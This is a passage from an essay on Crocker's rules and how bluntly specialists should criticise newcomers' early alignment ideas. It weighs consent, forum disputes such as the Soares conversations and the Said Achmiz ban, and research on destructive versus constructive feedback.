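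Critics may also stay polite after a writer declares Crocker's rules. In the discussion under bogus's post, one commenter intends to be polite to everyone, whatever they have declared. Another thinks this can itself be rude, and imagines a writer called Alan whose essays nobody upvotes. Alan's friends know what is wrong with the essays but tell him so gently that he misses it. He begs them to be blunt and declares Crocker's rules, but gets more gentle hints. A third commenter thinks people may refuse such a request but should do so openly instead of pretending to comply. This seems the fairest position, since Alan could then ask somebody else.

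The statement is harder to interpret on insults, because Yudkowsky writes that anyone may call the declarer a moron and claim to be doing them a favour. The permission covers messages optimised for information, and insults rarely contain any, so critics have no reason to add them even though the declarer has given up the right to complain if one slips out. As the meetup guide points out, a reminder to take off your shoes is more efficient without the word "moron". An irritated critic might answer that anger is information too, because it shows how hopeless they find the idea, but they could convey that by writing "I think this whole approach is hopeless", which the author can also dispute.

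Another commenter on bogus's post compares four replies to the same essay. The gentlest calls it pretty good and suggests small changes. The second politely admits to not liking it. The third says the essay is badly written, gives reasons, and recommends a complete rewrite. The last calls it the stupidest piece of trash the critic has seen all week. The commenter thinks Crocker's rules allow all four, but that Alan loses nothing if his friends refuse to send the last one.

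The commenter who invented Alan then scores the replies for politeness, from +10 for criticism so courteous that it sounds like approval to −10 for abuse. The demand for a rewrite scores +2 if it includes hints that Alan can use and −2 if it doesn't, and the abusive reply scores −9. The commenter thinks people who declare Crocker's rules mostly want their critics to move from about +9 to +3. That drop is close to the difference between the specialist's softened reply to the ratings proposal and the terse reasoned verdict.

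Nobody in the discussion has much evidence that declaring Crocker's rules works. The participant bogus cites one report that declaring them helped people change their minds in live conversations, but grants that something else may have been responsible. One commenter asks how many useful exchanges the rules have produced in at least ten years and gets no figure. Another observes that a salesperson on commission will keep flattering a customer who declares them. The rules help only when critics have something useful to say and are holding back out of politeness. This is often true of a specialist who has already recognised the flaw in a stranger's proposal, so early alignment ideas are a promising use for the rules.

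### The exchange of September 1999

Yudkowsky (1999) explained Crocker's rules and declared that he followed them in *Crocker's Rules (WAS: Women, fire...)*, a post to the Extropians mailing list, whose members discussed how technology might transform human life. He meant that anyone could say anything to him, and that he would be at fault if he took offence. He was not claiming that he could say anything to other people and blame them for being offended. He thought the rules benefited him, because people could communicate with him faster and tell him unpleasant truths.

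Within hours, another member, Hal Finney, raised several objections, which Yudkowsky (1999) quoted and answered one by one in *Re: Crocker's Rules*. Finney expected the rules to cause "tremendous friction", since their followers would keep offending the large majority who hadn't adopted them and would waste time clearing up the misunderstandings. Yudkowsky answered that the rules are about what people read and place no conditions on what they write. This answers Finney's objection as long as everyone remembers it, but the friction returns when someone treats their own declaration as permission to be blunt with others, the mistake anticipated in the meetup guide.

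Finney also worried that people might try not to take offence, fail, and hide the hurt from others or even from themselves, which could lead to resentment. Yudkowsky repeated that the rules concern listening, and that people without sensibilities to hurt would rarely get hurt. But Finney was already talking about listeners who only think they have reached that state. Yudkowsky then conceded part of the objection, saying he "wouldn't want people adopting Crocker's Rules as the result of peer pressure". He thought people who adopted them before they were ready would probably permanently damage their chances of learning the discipline.

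Finney took his own policy from the design of computer protocols: "be conservative in what you send and be liberal in what you accept". Yudkowsky said this was more or less what he meant. He compared a declaration of Crocker's rules to a sticker promising that no message can crash the recipient's system, not to a notice that the system may send out random noise.

Finney and Yudkowsky still disagreed about what the sender should do. Under Finney's policy, a reviewer would keep softening criticism for an author who no longer needed it softened. Yudkowsky agreed that politeness exists for a reason, but he didn't want senders to spend time on it when the recipient had removed that reason. A declaration has to be public because, as he noted, people can follow the rules privately by not getting angry, but they get quicker messages only if others know.

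The next day, Dan Fabulich argued that if the rules are as good as Yudkowsky claimed, everyone ought to follow them. He reasoned that anyone who doesn't must then be lazy or stupid, and that it is hard to be civil to people you consider inferior. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Re: Crocker's Rules vs. Politeness* that by the same argument, anyone who isn't an Olympic swimmer is doing something wrong. He regarded following the rules as a skill that takes great effort to develop, saw no moral obligation to adopt them, and would stay polite to people who hadn't.

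This answers Fabulich's logic, but newcomers still have to worry about what others will infer if they don't declare the rules. In his opening message, Yudkowsky hoped that the discipline would spread and drive out a "sick culture" of manners based on dominance and fear. The sl4.org statement warns people not to declare the rules unless they have the mental discipline for them. A newcomer who reads both could easily decide that not declaring looks weak, which creates the peer pressure Yudkowsky said he didn't want.

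### Knowing what is coming

Consent is valid only if people know roughly what they are agreeing to and are free to refuse. The agreement also needs limits, and people must be able to withdraw from it. A newcomer who wants a senior researcher's attention may have trouble with each of these conditions.

Newcomers who have never had an idea rejected by a specialist don't know how they will react. They may not know the specialist either, and some blunt critics stay calm while others are visibly frustrated. *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa's MIRI Research Experience*, from October 2023, contains an argument about whether Nate Soares had prepared people for his manner in conversations about research.

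Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, talked with Soares in July 2022 and came away less enthusiastic about alignment theory. He told Soares afterwards that he hadn't consented to such a conversation, and wouldn't have agreed to talk if he had known what it would be like. Soares apologised and wrote that he should give his list of warnings to anyone who asked to discuss alignment ideas with him, not only to people he was about to work with. By 2023 Turner believed that most people who had started working with Soares since then had not been warned. He didn't want Soares banished, but he thought that people who find ordinary courtesy a burden should at least explain their style beforehand and help others maintain their limits.

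Turner originally wrote that nobody received a warning. Soares, however, recalled taking Vivek Hebbar aside and giving him a long list of reasons why Soares might be unpleasant to work with, including his frustration. As Soares remembered it, Hebbar asked a few questions and said he wasn't too worried. Hebbar remembered this only vaguely but trusted Soares's account. Turner corrected his claim, but he didn't think a warning that Hebbar could forget was sufficient.

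Soares had planned to work only with Hebbar, who had a budget to hire other people, and he assumed that Hebbar would tell them what to expect. Then Hebbar's employees began joining the calls. Over several months, Soares came to give feedback on everyone's work, but the change never seemed sharp enough to prompt a warning. He thought his main mistake was relying on Hebbar to prepare the employees without asking him to or checking, and he agreed that he should have warned them directly. He also said that he had felt despair with Hebbar's team, whereas with Turner he had felt frustration, and he believed he had avoided repeating his earlier errors.

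They also disagreed about what Soares had promised. Turner took the July message as a commitment to warn people from then on. Soares said he had meant to add warnings to his list of sensible things to try, without committing to give one every time.

Soares expanded his list into a communication handbook. It has twelve headings for ways a conversation with him may go wrong, including frustration, condescension and dismissal, and it describes other conversational styles that people can request. Peter Barnett recalls that the team got the handbook only after its first in-person meetings, in December 2022. Someone who knew Soares sent it after the team asked for tips. By the time Jeremy Gillen joined, the others could tell him about the difficulties. Gillen thought Soares had communicated his style and was roughly as respectful as Thomas Kwa, though Gillen considered himself unusually compatible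 with that style.

One commenter found the handbook endearing but wanted a shorter one, with examples of the best and worst conversations and the number of people who had reported each. The commenter added that Soares had already done more than most, since almost nobody writes such a handbook. Examples would still help, because newcomers can't tell from a heading such as "Harshness" how harsh the conversations get. A reviewer of early ideas could easily provide examples by linking to three past replies, so that authors could see what they were asking for.

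### Being free to refuse

Soares doubted that warnings change what people choose. If two people at a whiteboard asked for his opinion on a technical question as he walked past, he could first warn them that he might show frustration or despair, but he was sceptical that anybody would then say no. Nobody who had the handbook had requested one of its other conversation styles. It seemed to help more when he noticed his own frustration building and suggested a change, or when he lay on the floor in a funny hat. He therefore saw warnings as one method among several. He wasn't convinced that he owed people warnings, though he said the discussion had moved him in that direction. In the meantime he had asked MIRI to consider a policy of warning new employees who might interact with him, and he wanted the organisation to go by other people's conclusions.

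His critics accepted part of this. Turner said that many people, himself included, aren't good enough at maintaining their limits to leave a conversation when it starts to feel bad. Barnett doubted that a warning would have changed anyone's decision to join the project, but he thought it would have helped the team prepare for the communication problems.

However, it does less to establish consent. If everyone says yes after hearing the warning, they may not mind, or they may feel unable to refuse. The second is quite likely for newcomers, who may hope that a senior researcher's interest will lead to a job or a grant.

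Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 of every 100 newcomers are comfortable with blunt feedback. A reviewer promises to answer everyone equally soon, whether or not they declare Crocker's rules. If 25 of the comfortable newcomers and 5 of the others declare them, then 25 of the 30 declarers, or 83%, are comfortable. If the reviewer instead answers only people who declare the rules, all 30 comfortable newcomers might do so, along with 60 of the other 70. Then only 30 of the 90 declarers, or 33%, are comfortable. That is close to the 30% among all newcomers, so the reviewer learns almost nothing from a declaration.

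Reviewers can therefore make consent more meaningful by giving people who don't declare Crocker's rules the same verdict and the same reason as quickly as they give them to people who do. This adds little time, since softening the feedback in the earlier example took between a few seconds and three minutes.

MIRI later went further when Lisa Thiergart, its new research manager, announced that new research staff would not need to interact with Soares by default. If he wanted to manage researchers again, any who were interested would go through "a rigorous consent process". They would read accounts like those in the discussion, talk to people who had worked with him, and see the handbook. They would then start with a trial period and could switch managers if there were problems. This process meets the conditions of consent that a single warning does not meet, though a stranger sending in one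 proposal doesn't need anything so elaborate.

Another commenter objected that a duty to warn should apply to both sides. The commenter thought it unfair to require lengthy disclaimers from "fighty" people, whose bluntness might hurt feelings, but not from "cooperative" people, whose complaints about tone might silence someone's view. The commenter preferred to develop a thick skin, and feared that people would otherwise learn to suppress others' opinions by sincerely taking offence at them. Soares also thought that each side broke norms the other considered basic, but he believed his seniority made him more responsible for making a conversation go well.

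The objection is right that authors have things to disclose too. Someone who wants encouragement more than a verdict should say so before a specialist spends an hour on the proposal. Both sides can have a duty to warn, but the senior researcher will usually have more to say. Senior researchers have usually had many such conversations and can tell newcomers how people tend to react, while newcomers presenting a first idea have no such experience to draw on.

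### A declaration for one draft

Suppose a newcomer sends a specialist the ratings proposal with this note: "Crocker's rules apply to this draft. Please tell me if the argument fails." Nobody suggested the note, and the specialist would have answered without it. Consent works best in cases like this. The specialist can send a terse, reasoned verdict and leave out the thanks.

The note doesn't invite the specialist to assess the author's talent, or to be equally blunt about another proposal next month. If the exchange turns into a call, the specialist should ask again, because the author agreed to a written message they could open when ready. Hebbar's employees gradually went from listening on a call to having their own work criticized, without anyone deciding that they should. Attaching a limit to each draft prevents that.

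Commenters on bogus's post also favoured limits. One understood the rules as normally lasting for a single conversation. Another recommended declaring them for particular subjects, settings or people, perhaps a close friend. People who declare the rules hear more criticism and so have to disagree with it more often, which this commenter thinks is very awkward with anyone but a close friend. A newcomer is likely to find disagreeing with a senior researcher harder still, which is another reason for the specialist to invite corrections.

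In the meetup guide *Crock, Crocker, Crockiest*, participants put on a yellow headband to invite information over niceness, or a green one to invite niceness over information, and can withdraw by taking it off at any time. A headband that someone is only holding doesn't count, and asking whether a headband counts is never considered rude. The idea of a visible signal came from stickers on name tags at a LessWrong gathering in 2022. The guide calls the exercise highly experimental and expects that someone will declare Crocker's rules before they are ready and get hurt.

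An author can also withdraw consent to bluntness in writing, by asking after the first reply for the next one to be gentler. This is harder than it should be because Yudkowsky's statement of the rules treats offence as the declarer's own fault, so asking to stop can feel like admitting failure. A reviewer can remove most of that embarrassment by simply agreeing and explaining the same flaw more gently.

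### Declaring because everyone else does

A second newcomer joins a discussion group in which every draft begins with a declaration of Crocker's rules. They would rather not declare them, but they copy the line because leaving it out might make them look fragile. This is the peer pressure that Yudkowsky warned against, and a reviewer can't detect it because the copied line is identical to a sincere one.

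The meetup guide tells organisers not to force anyone to take part, partly because facing a whole room of people who seem rude is worse than facing one. It also rejects the idea of an event at which everybody would gradually become nicer, then blunter, as the evening went on, because this would apply the rules to people who weren't ready for them. A group in which everyone declares Crocker's rules by custom has the same problem.

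The guide's two headband colours are a better model because people who want niceness wear a headband too, so they don't stand out as the only ones without one. A group that reads drafts could likewise ask every author to choose between "verdict and reason only" and "verdict and reason, with some context", since neither option sounds braver than the other.

A reviewer who can't find out what the author wants should include a little courtesy, because including it needlessly is a much smaller mistake than wrongly leaving it out. An author who wanted none has to read one unnecessary line, but without it, an author who had only copied the declaration would receive treatment they never freely accepted.

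### A public thread

A third newcomer posts the ratings proposal on a forum and sincerely consents to bluntness by declaring Crocker's rules. A specialist replies bluntly in the thread, where hundreds of other people who haven't consented may read it.

Some readers probably have the same idea as the author, because newcomers often start from the same few. Saying plainly that the idea fails, and why, doesn't wrong these readers. Nobody needs permission to argue in public that a proposal fails, and they learn about the flaw without having to submit anything. But if the specialist adds that only a fool would propose such a thing, the remark also insults these readers, who haven't agreed to overlook insults as the author has.

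Readers may also miss the declaration and conclude that the forum treats every beginner this bluntly. The specialist can prevent this by opening with "You asked for this without cushioning". If a second newcomer defends the proposal, the specialist has to be polite to them, because the author's declaration covers only messages to the author.

One commenter on bogus's post thought LessWrong users declared Crocker's rules, or acted as if they had, so often that the site might as well put them on its banner. Another replied that the choice belongs to the person receiving the criticism, and that people who are more bothered by frank criticism "should not be made unwelcome here". A third suspected that many users would treat an explicit norm as blanket permission to be rude.

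Defenders of a blunt default could argue that people consent by joining, as they do at a boxing club. This argument works for a small group that people can easily avoid. One commenter suggests that colleagues could agree to criticise each other's work directly. The argument is weaker for a main forum in a small field, because newcomers who stay away lose access to the people whose opinions they need. Such a forum can still encourage clear verdicts with reasons, but it has to defend that policy by its effects and can't claim that newcomers have agreed to go without courtesy.

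An author who declares Crocker's rules for one draft has agreed only to unsoftened criticism, even if they know the critic and feel free to refuse. They agreed to this to learn more about the proposal, and the critic's contempt for them wouldn't help them do that.

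## Whether bluntness serves the learner or the critic

A critic can stay within what an author has agreed to and still be blunt mainly for their own convenience. An author who declares Crocker's rules gives up the right to complain about a reply, but may still gain nothing from it. The convenience charge, that critics defend bluntness as a benefit to learners when it mainly saves critics effort, combines four claims:

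- Critics are blunt because it is easier or more satisfying.
- Learners bear the costs of bluntness while critics keep the savings.
- Nobody has measured whether learners gain.
- High status shields critics from the consequences of being harsh.

Claims about a critic's motives need different evidence from claims about how blunt feedback affects learners, because a critic who is showing off can give excellent advice and a well-meaning one can drive people out of the field.

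### Looking clever

Readers may encourage critics to be negative by admiring them for it. The psychologist Teresa Amabile tested this in *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983). As The Dish (2014) describes the study, she took two book reviews by the same person from an issue of The New York Times, removed the name, and rewrote each in a positive and a negative version. She then asked 55 students how intelligent the reviewers were. They thought the negative reviewer was smarter, "by a lot" in Amabile's words, and more competent, but less warm and more cruel. The students weren't picking up a real difference in intelligence, because one person had written both reviews.

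Bakadesuyo's *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent than positive people* quotes part of the paper's abstract. The excerpt presents the result as support for the idea that intellectually insecure people criticise to look good, and mentions earlier research with apparently contradictory results. Progress-Focused's *The cruelty incentive* (2023) describes a companion finding that people judged more negatively when they believed their audience had higher status than they did.

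These results show that critics can gain from being negative, but not how often they are negative for that reason. Amabile also compared negative reviews with positive ones, so a courteous rejection might have impressed the students just as much as a blunt one. The incentive is probably weak for an established specialist who emails a stranger, since nobody else will read the reply. It is stronger for a junior researcher commenting on a forum that senior people read. Leaving early ideas to peer critics therefore saves senior researchers' time, but relies on people with a stronger incentive to be negative.

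Harshness may not even benefit the critic. The Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* argues that savage reviews make the reviewer look bad, and that their targets tend to fight or avoid the reviewer, who then loses a possible colleague. That is one writer's opinion, but it fits Amabile's finding that students liked the negative reviewers less.

A critic who points out that raters will reward a convincing wrong answer is right even if the motive is vanity. Motive matters more when the author has to take the verdict on trust. In the earlier example, the reviewer rejected 80% of bad ideas and 30% of good ones, so a rejection was 2.7 times as likely for a bad idea as for a good one. Suppose the wish to look clever makes the reviewer also reject a fifth of the ideas they would otherwise have passed. The rates rise to 84% and 44%, and a rejection is then only 1.9 times as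 likely for a bad idea as for a good one. If the reviewer gives a reason, the author can check it without having to guess at the motive.

### Bad news and destructive criticism

Psychologists have studied feedback for decades, though mostly on tasks unlike alignment research. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 measured effects based on 23,663 observations. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations. If performance follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a randomly chosen person who got feedback would outperform one who didn't about 61% of the time.

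But more than a third of the effects were negative, meaning that feedback made performance worse. *Performance Management* gives the share as 38%, or about 230 of the 607. Kluger and DeNisi concluded that chance variation between samples couldn't explain this. A later evidence review by CEBMa compares their average with a larger one, 0.73, from John Hattie's review of 23 meta-analyses, and notes that several meta-analyses have found highly variable effects. The CEBMa review didn't re-analyse the original data, but it also supports caution about relying on the average.

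In a later summary, Kluger and DeNisi report that information about failure and information about success had the same effect on average, so bad news alone doesn't explain the bad results. In one experiment, *Effects of feedback sign and credibility on goal setting and task performance*, people who received negative feedback did better than those who received positive feedback. They also set higher goals and performed better when the negative feedback was more credible. A specialist who names the flaw is presumably more credible than one who only says that an idea fails.

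This evidence favours telling people plainly that they have failed over hiding it. It is much weaker evidence about softening, because the studies compared bad news with good news, while the dispute over bluntness is about whether to cushion bad news.

Kluger and DeNisi's account of when feedback works is more useful here. LX Research's *Performance support* reproduces their conclusion that feedback is likely to help a lot if the task is familiar, the feedback helps people learn, and it directs their attention to the gap between their work and the standard rather than to themselves. The harsh reply to the ratings proposal ("Another one who hasn't read anything") directs attention to the author, but so does "You've clearly thought hard about it" in the softened reply, and possibly the expression of confidence in wise feedback. A reviewer who wants to be kind without this risk can thank the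 author for the draft or praise something in it. Newcomers to alignment are also doing an unfamiliar task, so they may gain less from feedback than the average suggests.

Research on harshness is less reassuring. Baron (1988), in *Negative effects of destructive criticism*, gave 83 undergraduates either constructive or destructive criticism of their work. The constructive version was specific and considerate, and didn't blame poor work on the student's character or ability. The destructive version was vague and inconsiderate, and blamed the student. One message said the whole thing needed to be fixed and suggested that the student hadn't tried or lacked talent. Students who received destructive criticism were angrier and more tense, and said they would be more likely to resist the critic in future disagreements.

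In Baron's second experiment, 106 undergraduates got destructive criticism, constructive criticism or no feedback on a first task. Those who got destructive criticism set lower goals for two further tasks and had less confidence in their ability to do them than either of the other groups. This suggests that no feedback can be better for the author of an early alignment idea than destructive feedback. In a later experiment with 93 university students, destructive feedback also reduced students' confidence, however well they had performed.

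In the third study, Baron surveyed 108 employees of a food-processing company, who rated 14 possible causes of conflict at work. They rated poor use of criticism as more important than competition over resources or disputes about who was responsible for what.

Baron's destructive message was vague, inconsiderate and personal, so the experiments don't show which of these caused the harm. The terse, reasoned verdict on the ratings proposal lacks consideration, but it is specific and doesn't blame the author. We therefore can't infer from Baron's results whether this reply would lower an author's goals.

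A bare verdict is closer to what Baron tested because it is also vague. *When Feedback Crosses the Line* (Zhao, Dunkailo and colleagues, 2026) lists "judgment without guidance" as a kind of destructive criticism, along with dismissiveness, attacks on character and public shaming. Its research with 402 full-time American employees links destructive criticism to lasting emotional harm, worse performance and people leaving their jobs. Employees usually depend on a boss more than an author depends on a stranger, so one email probably does less harm. But a bare verdict is a judgment without guidance, so it may still do harm even if it contains no insult.

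People whose ideas are rejected may also look for someone who disagrees with the rejection. People Matters' *Negative feedback can do more harm than good* describes research in which people whose colleagues rated them lower than they rated themselves went "shopping" for new relationships that would confirm their self-assessment. A newcomer with a rejected idea can seek similar confirmation from a chatbot in seconds.

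### Who pays and who gains

The charge that bluntness serves the critic's convenience is most persuasive when a conversation is very hard on the learner but easy for the critic. Alex Turner's account of a ninety-minute conversation with Nate Soares in July 2022 is an example. Turner later wrote that he would give up a tenth of his available money to erase the conversation and its emotional effects from his life. He had admired Soares, which made it worse. Afterwards he kept thinking about the conversation and berated himself for minding so much. He had wanted Soares to engage with his claims and not insult his reasoning, and he described what he got as more "aggression and meanness" than criticism.

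Soares didn't dispute the broad picture. He thought an onlooker would have seen him frustrated, raising his voice and giving some mean replies. He had apologised at the time, and said that because of his seniority he apologised rather than criticised when conversations went badly. He also objected to the idea that he found ordinary courtesy a burden. Turner found this hard to take seriously, and thought that discussing norms with Soares turned a simple request to be nice into a painful negotiation.

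Other people had better experiences. Turner himself reported that a fair number of the current and former MIRI employees he had talked to had basically fine interactions with Soares, and Jeremy Gillen valued Soares's advice highly. Nobody surveyed everyone who had talked to Soares, so it is unclear how common either experience was, but these accounts show that the same critic can be very useful to one person and very harmful to another.

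By both men's accounts the conversation was harsh as well as blunt, so it mainly shows the harm that harshness can do. The harshness also hindered Soares's own aims, because Turner said he would have been more open to Soares's views if Soares had behaved reasonably. Critics who want people to drop bad ideas therefore have their own reason to avoid making feedback painful to hear.

A critic who gives short written verdicts doesn't necessarily keep the time saved. In the earlier example, a specialist with an hour a week could answer five authors with plain verdicts or four with softened ones. If the specialist spends the full hour either way, the time saved goes to a fifth author. At 3.1 months saved per author, five plain replies save 15.5 months and four softened ones save 12.4. The softened replies would have to save each author about 3.9 months to match the plain ones. But if the specialist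 answers four authors either way and stops twelve minutes early, the critic keeps the time saved, and the charge is correct.

The lightest courtesy, such as a five-second thank-you, is much easier to justify. It takes so little time that it is worthwhile if it saves each author about half a day more, which it could do by making the author slightly more willing to believe the verdict or ask about it.

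Defenders of bluntness have a stronger argument when the alternative is silence, because a useful reply helps a stranger even if it was also convenient to write. Reviewers are scarce, and they are most likely to keep answering if their replies take little effort. This argument supports any reply that leaves the author better off than no reply would. A terse, reasoned verdict usually does, but Baron's second experiment is a reason to doubt that a harsh reply does.

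Another defence is that some kinds of kindness take much more than five seconds. In the discussion about Soares, a commenter rejected the idea that critics should make people feel heard and understood, saying this could take a lot of effort unrelated to the purpose of the conversation. People also easily feel dismissed when discussing whether their work is making progress on something they have arranged their lives around, even if what they hear is true and useful.

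This is right about strangers. A reviewer can't make someone feel understood in two minutes, and may not understand them. Another participant agreed that nobody could guarantee it, but thought Soares should have taken some measures to stop people from consistently feeling dismissed, since he had spent more than 200 hours talking with the team. Turner asked for less than either of them, wanting critics not to be openly rude and aggressive without consent, and to meet something close to ordinary professional standards. Doing this takes self-control but almost no time.

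### What nobody has measured

Nobody seems to have measured whether learners gain from bluntness. None of the research on feedback or honesty compares newcomers to alignment who got a verdict bluntly with those who got the same verdict courteously.

The field hasn't measured the effects of far larger interventions either. In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety posted on the Effective Altruism Forum an audit of 17 talent programmes, including MATS, where johnswentworth had taught. None had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began. Only two gave a response rate for the surveys behind their claims. The specialist estimated that such programmes had received at least $70 million.

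Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme shares a lot of data and that a funder had investigated its impact in detail but not published the results. In a survey from two years earlier, 78% of respondents had said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. The auditor objected that people motivated enough to join might have published anyway, and that asking them can't settle whether they would have. Kidd also argued that randomly assigning places would waste the time of scarce mentors, who want to choose their own fellows. The auditor had suggested comparing people just above the admission threshold with people just below it, which would be less disruptive.

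The lack of a comparison group doesn't show that a programme fails, and the audit didn't cover how mentors phrase criticism. But if programmes with staff, applicants and millions of dollars haven't used a comparison group, a reviewer who replies to strangers in spare moments is unlikely to know how those replies affect the people who receive them, and defenders of courtesy lack that evidence too.

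Testing the wording of replies would be much easier than testing a fellowship. A contest could give every author a verdict and a reason, and add one courteous sentence to a random selection of the replies. Three months later, judges who don't know which reply each author received could check who had dropped the flawed idea and who had gone on to a better one.

The main difficulty in testing blunt replies against courteous ones is finding enough authors. Suppose 50% move on to a better idea after a blunt reply and 60% after a courteous one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the organisers would need about 390 authors in each group, or 780 in total. ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge received 197 proposals, enough to detect a rise from 50% to 70% but probably not to 60%. A forum could collect more. LessWrong's moderators check roughly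 30 new users each morning, and if a quarter of them had submitted a real idea, the site would reach 780 in about three and a half months.

Until somebody runs such a trial, a reviewer's own experience is a poor substitute, because authors discouraged enough to leave don't tell the reviewer, while those who found the bluntness useful may thank the reviewer years later.

### What status protects

A commenter in the discussion about Soares had struggled with anger since childhood, and fear of losing a job, friends and standing gave them a strong reason to control it. The commenter thought Soares had never learned to control his own anger because his status removed that pressure. Soares told other critics that he had worked on the problem with some success and had greatly reduced the number of people reporting to him. His reply and MIRI's later consent process suggest that his status didn't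 protect him from all consequences, but they came after other people had lived with the effects of his behavior for some time.

Status can also keep critics from learning how their manner affects people. After Yudkowsky published *List of Lethalities*, a mathematics graduate student moving into alignment wrote a list of disagreements with it, but kept the list private and mentioned it only after Paul Christiano had published a similar response. Yudkowsky asked, "Why privately?!" The student's main reason was that turning the notes into a proper post would take work. The next was fear that readers would see "a self-impressed newcomer", which could hurt a career that was just beginning. Another commenter told Yudkowsky that when someone so respected writes angrily about how useless everyone's efforts are, people stop proposing plans.

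Yudkowsky suspected that people were afraid of pushback from others as well as from him. He may be right, since admirers can copy a senior critic's manner without the same knowledge. But he had to ask why someone would keep disagreement private, which suggests that he couldn't see the effect from his position.

Some newcomers trust a blunt senior critic more. One commenter in the same discussion would have taken a plan to Yudkowsky first because he so obviously wasn't trying to seem professional or impressive, which made it easier for the commenter to tell what he was aiming at. People who felt this way were also the most likely to stay and say so.

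### The ban on Said Achmiz

LessWrong's moderators have been unusually open about weighing a critic's value against the burden on authors. Said Achmiz was a prolific commenter who often asked authors to define a term or give an example. In August 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, banned him for three years. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka (2025) says he had spent around a hundred hours almost every year for seven years trying to get Achmiz to comment differently.

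Habryka feared that the site might become like LinkedIn, where people protect each other's reputations by saying nothing bad about anyone, and he accepted that Achmiz's harsh criticism helped prevent this. Achmiz's work on related websites had also made the moderators slower to ban him. But Habryka worried even more about a culture of sneering, in which commenters tear ideas down without helping anyone think better.

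Habryka's main argument was about effort. He guessed that answering a critical comment well takes about five times as long as writing it. This hardly matters for a single reply to the ratings proposal, because two minutes of a reviewer's time and ten of the author's are little compared with the months at stake. But a critic who asks twenty such questions spends 40 minutes and creates more than three hours of work for the author. Achmiz also held that readers should think authors ignorant if they don't answer a simple request for clarification. Habryka thought this made it hard for authors to ignore Achmiz, even though the moderators had said they could.

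The moderators had tried less severe measures, including warnings, a three-month limit on how often Achmiz could comment, and tools that let authors ban him from their own posts. According to Habryka, Achmiz then argued that authors deserved criticism for using those tools. One proposal before the ban was to pay him between $10,000 and $100,000 to change his style or comment less. Seven established users outside the moderation team had complained about him, and one of them gave him as the reason for leaving.

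*Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*, by a friend of Achmiz who has written more than a hundred LessWrong posts, objects that Habryka describes criticism as if it were punishment. The friend says Habryka rarely asks whether the criticism was correct, which matters when Achmiz calls an explanation confused. The friend also thinks it was enough to let individual authors ban him. As an example of what the site would lose, the friend describes an analogy that Achmiz kept objecting to by email until the friend cut it and the passage became clear. A more tactful reader would have noticed that the friend loved the analogy and given in. Achmiz replied that the moderators had started most of the enormous arguments about him and kept them going.

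The friend is right that moderators should consider whether criticism is true. But a true comment may not be worth the author's time if the point is minor and dealing with it takes an evening. Evidence about the total harm from such criticism is also disputed. In the discussion under Benquo's *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?* (2025), a participant guesses that fights with Achmiz played "a non-trivial role" in Benquo leaving the site, but nobody counted the authors who stayed because critics like Achmiz made it worth reading.

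The ban is weak evidence against blunt verdicts, because much of Habryka's complaint was that Achmiz wasn't blunt enough. In one exchange Achmiz quoted two passages from an essay by Benquo and added only "Hm." He meant that the passages gave inconsistent accounts of good teaching, but Benquo had to work this out. Habryka thought such comments implied a harsh judgement that the critic could later deny having made. A reviewer who writes that a proposal fails, and why, has made a claim that the author can hold them to. Adding that no answer is necessary also removes most of the pressure to respond.

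A rule against hurting authors would still be a bad one, because people could use it to silence true criticism. The sentence about convincing wrong answers may badly hurt an author who has spent six months on the ratings proposal, but that author needs to hear it more than anyone. A rule against contempt, or against endless demands for answers, restricts how critics behave without letting authors block criticism because it hurts.

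### If a kinder reply took the same time

Critics who defend bluntness as a way to save time can test that defence by asking whether they would still send the blunt version if a kinder one with the same verdict and reason took no longer to write. Critics who keep a courteous sentence ready to paste nearly face this choice already.

A critic sending the terse reasoned verdict on the ratings proposal might answer that they would happily add thanks. In that case they left it out to save time, and they can add it now in five seconds. Another critic might still leave it out because the author declared Crocker's rules for that draft, or because previous authors took thanks as encouragement to carry on. Those reasons concern the learner, and the author can check the first and dispute the second. If the critic can think of no reason except that the blunt version feels better to write, the charge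 of convenience is correct about the motive. The reply can still be worth sending, because the author still learns of the flaw.

A bare verdict helps the author less than one that names the flaw. "This does not solve alignment" has five words, and so does "Fails: raters reward convincing errors." A critic who knows the flaw saves no time by leaving it out. They may be hoping to avoid an argument, which is convenient for them but doesn't help the author. A critic who hasn't found the flaw can write "I doubt this works, but I haven't checked why," which is more honest than the bare verdict and takes only a few seconds longer.

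The defence fails for the harsh reply to the ratings proposal because a more useful reply would have been shorter. The harsh reply takes 17 words, whereas "This fails: raters reward what looks good, so a convincing wrong answer scores well" takes 14 and is also kinder. The insult may well have come more easily to an exhausted critic, but that ease benefited the critic rather than the learner.
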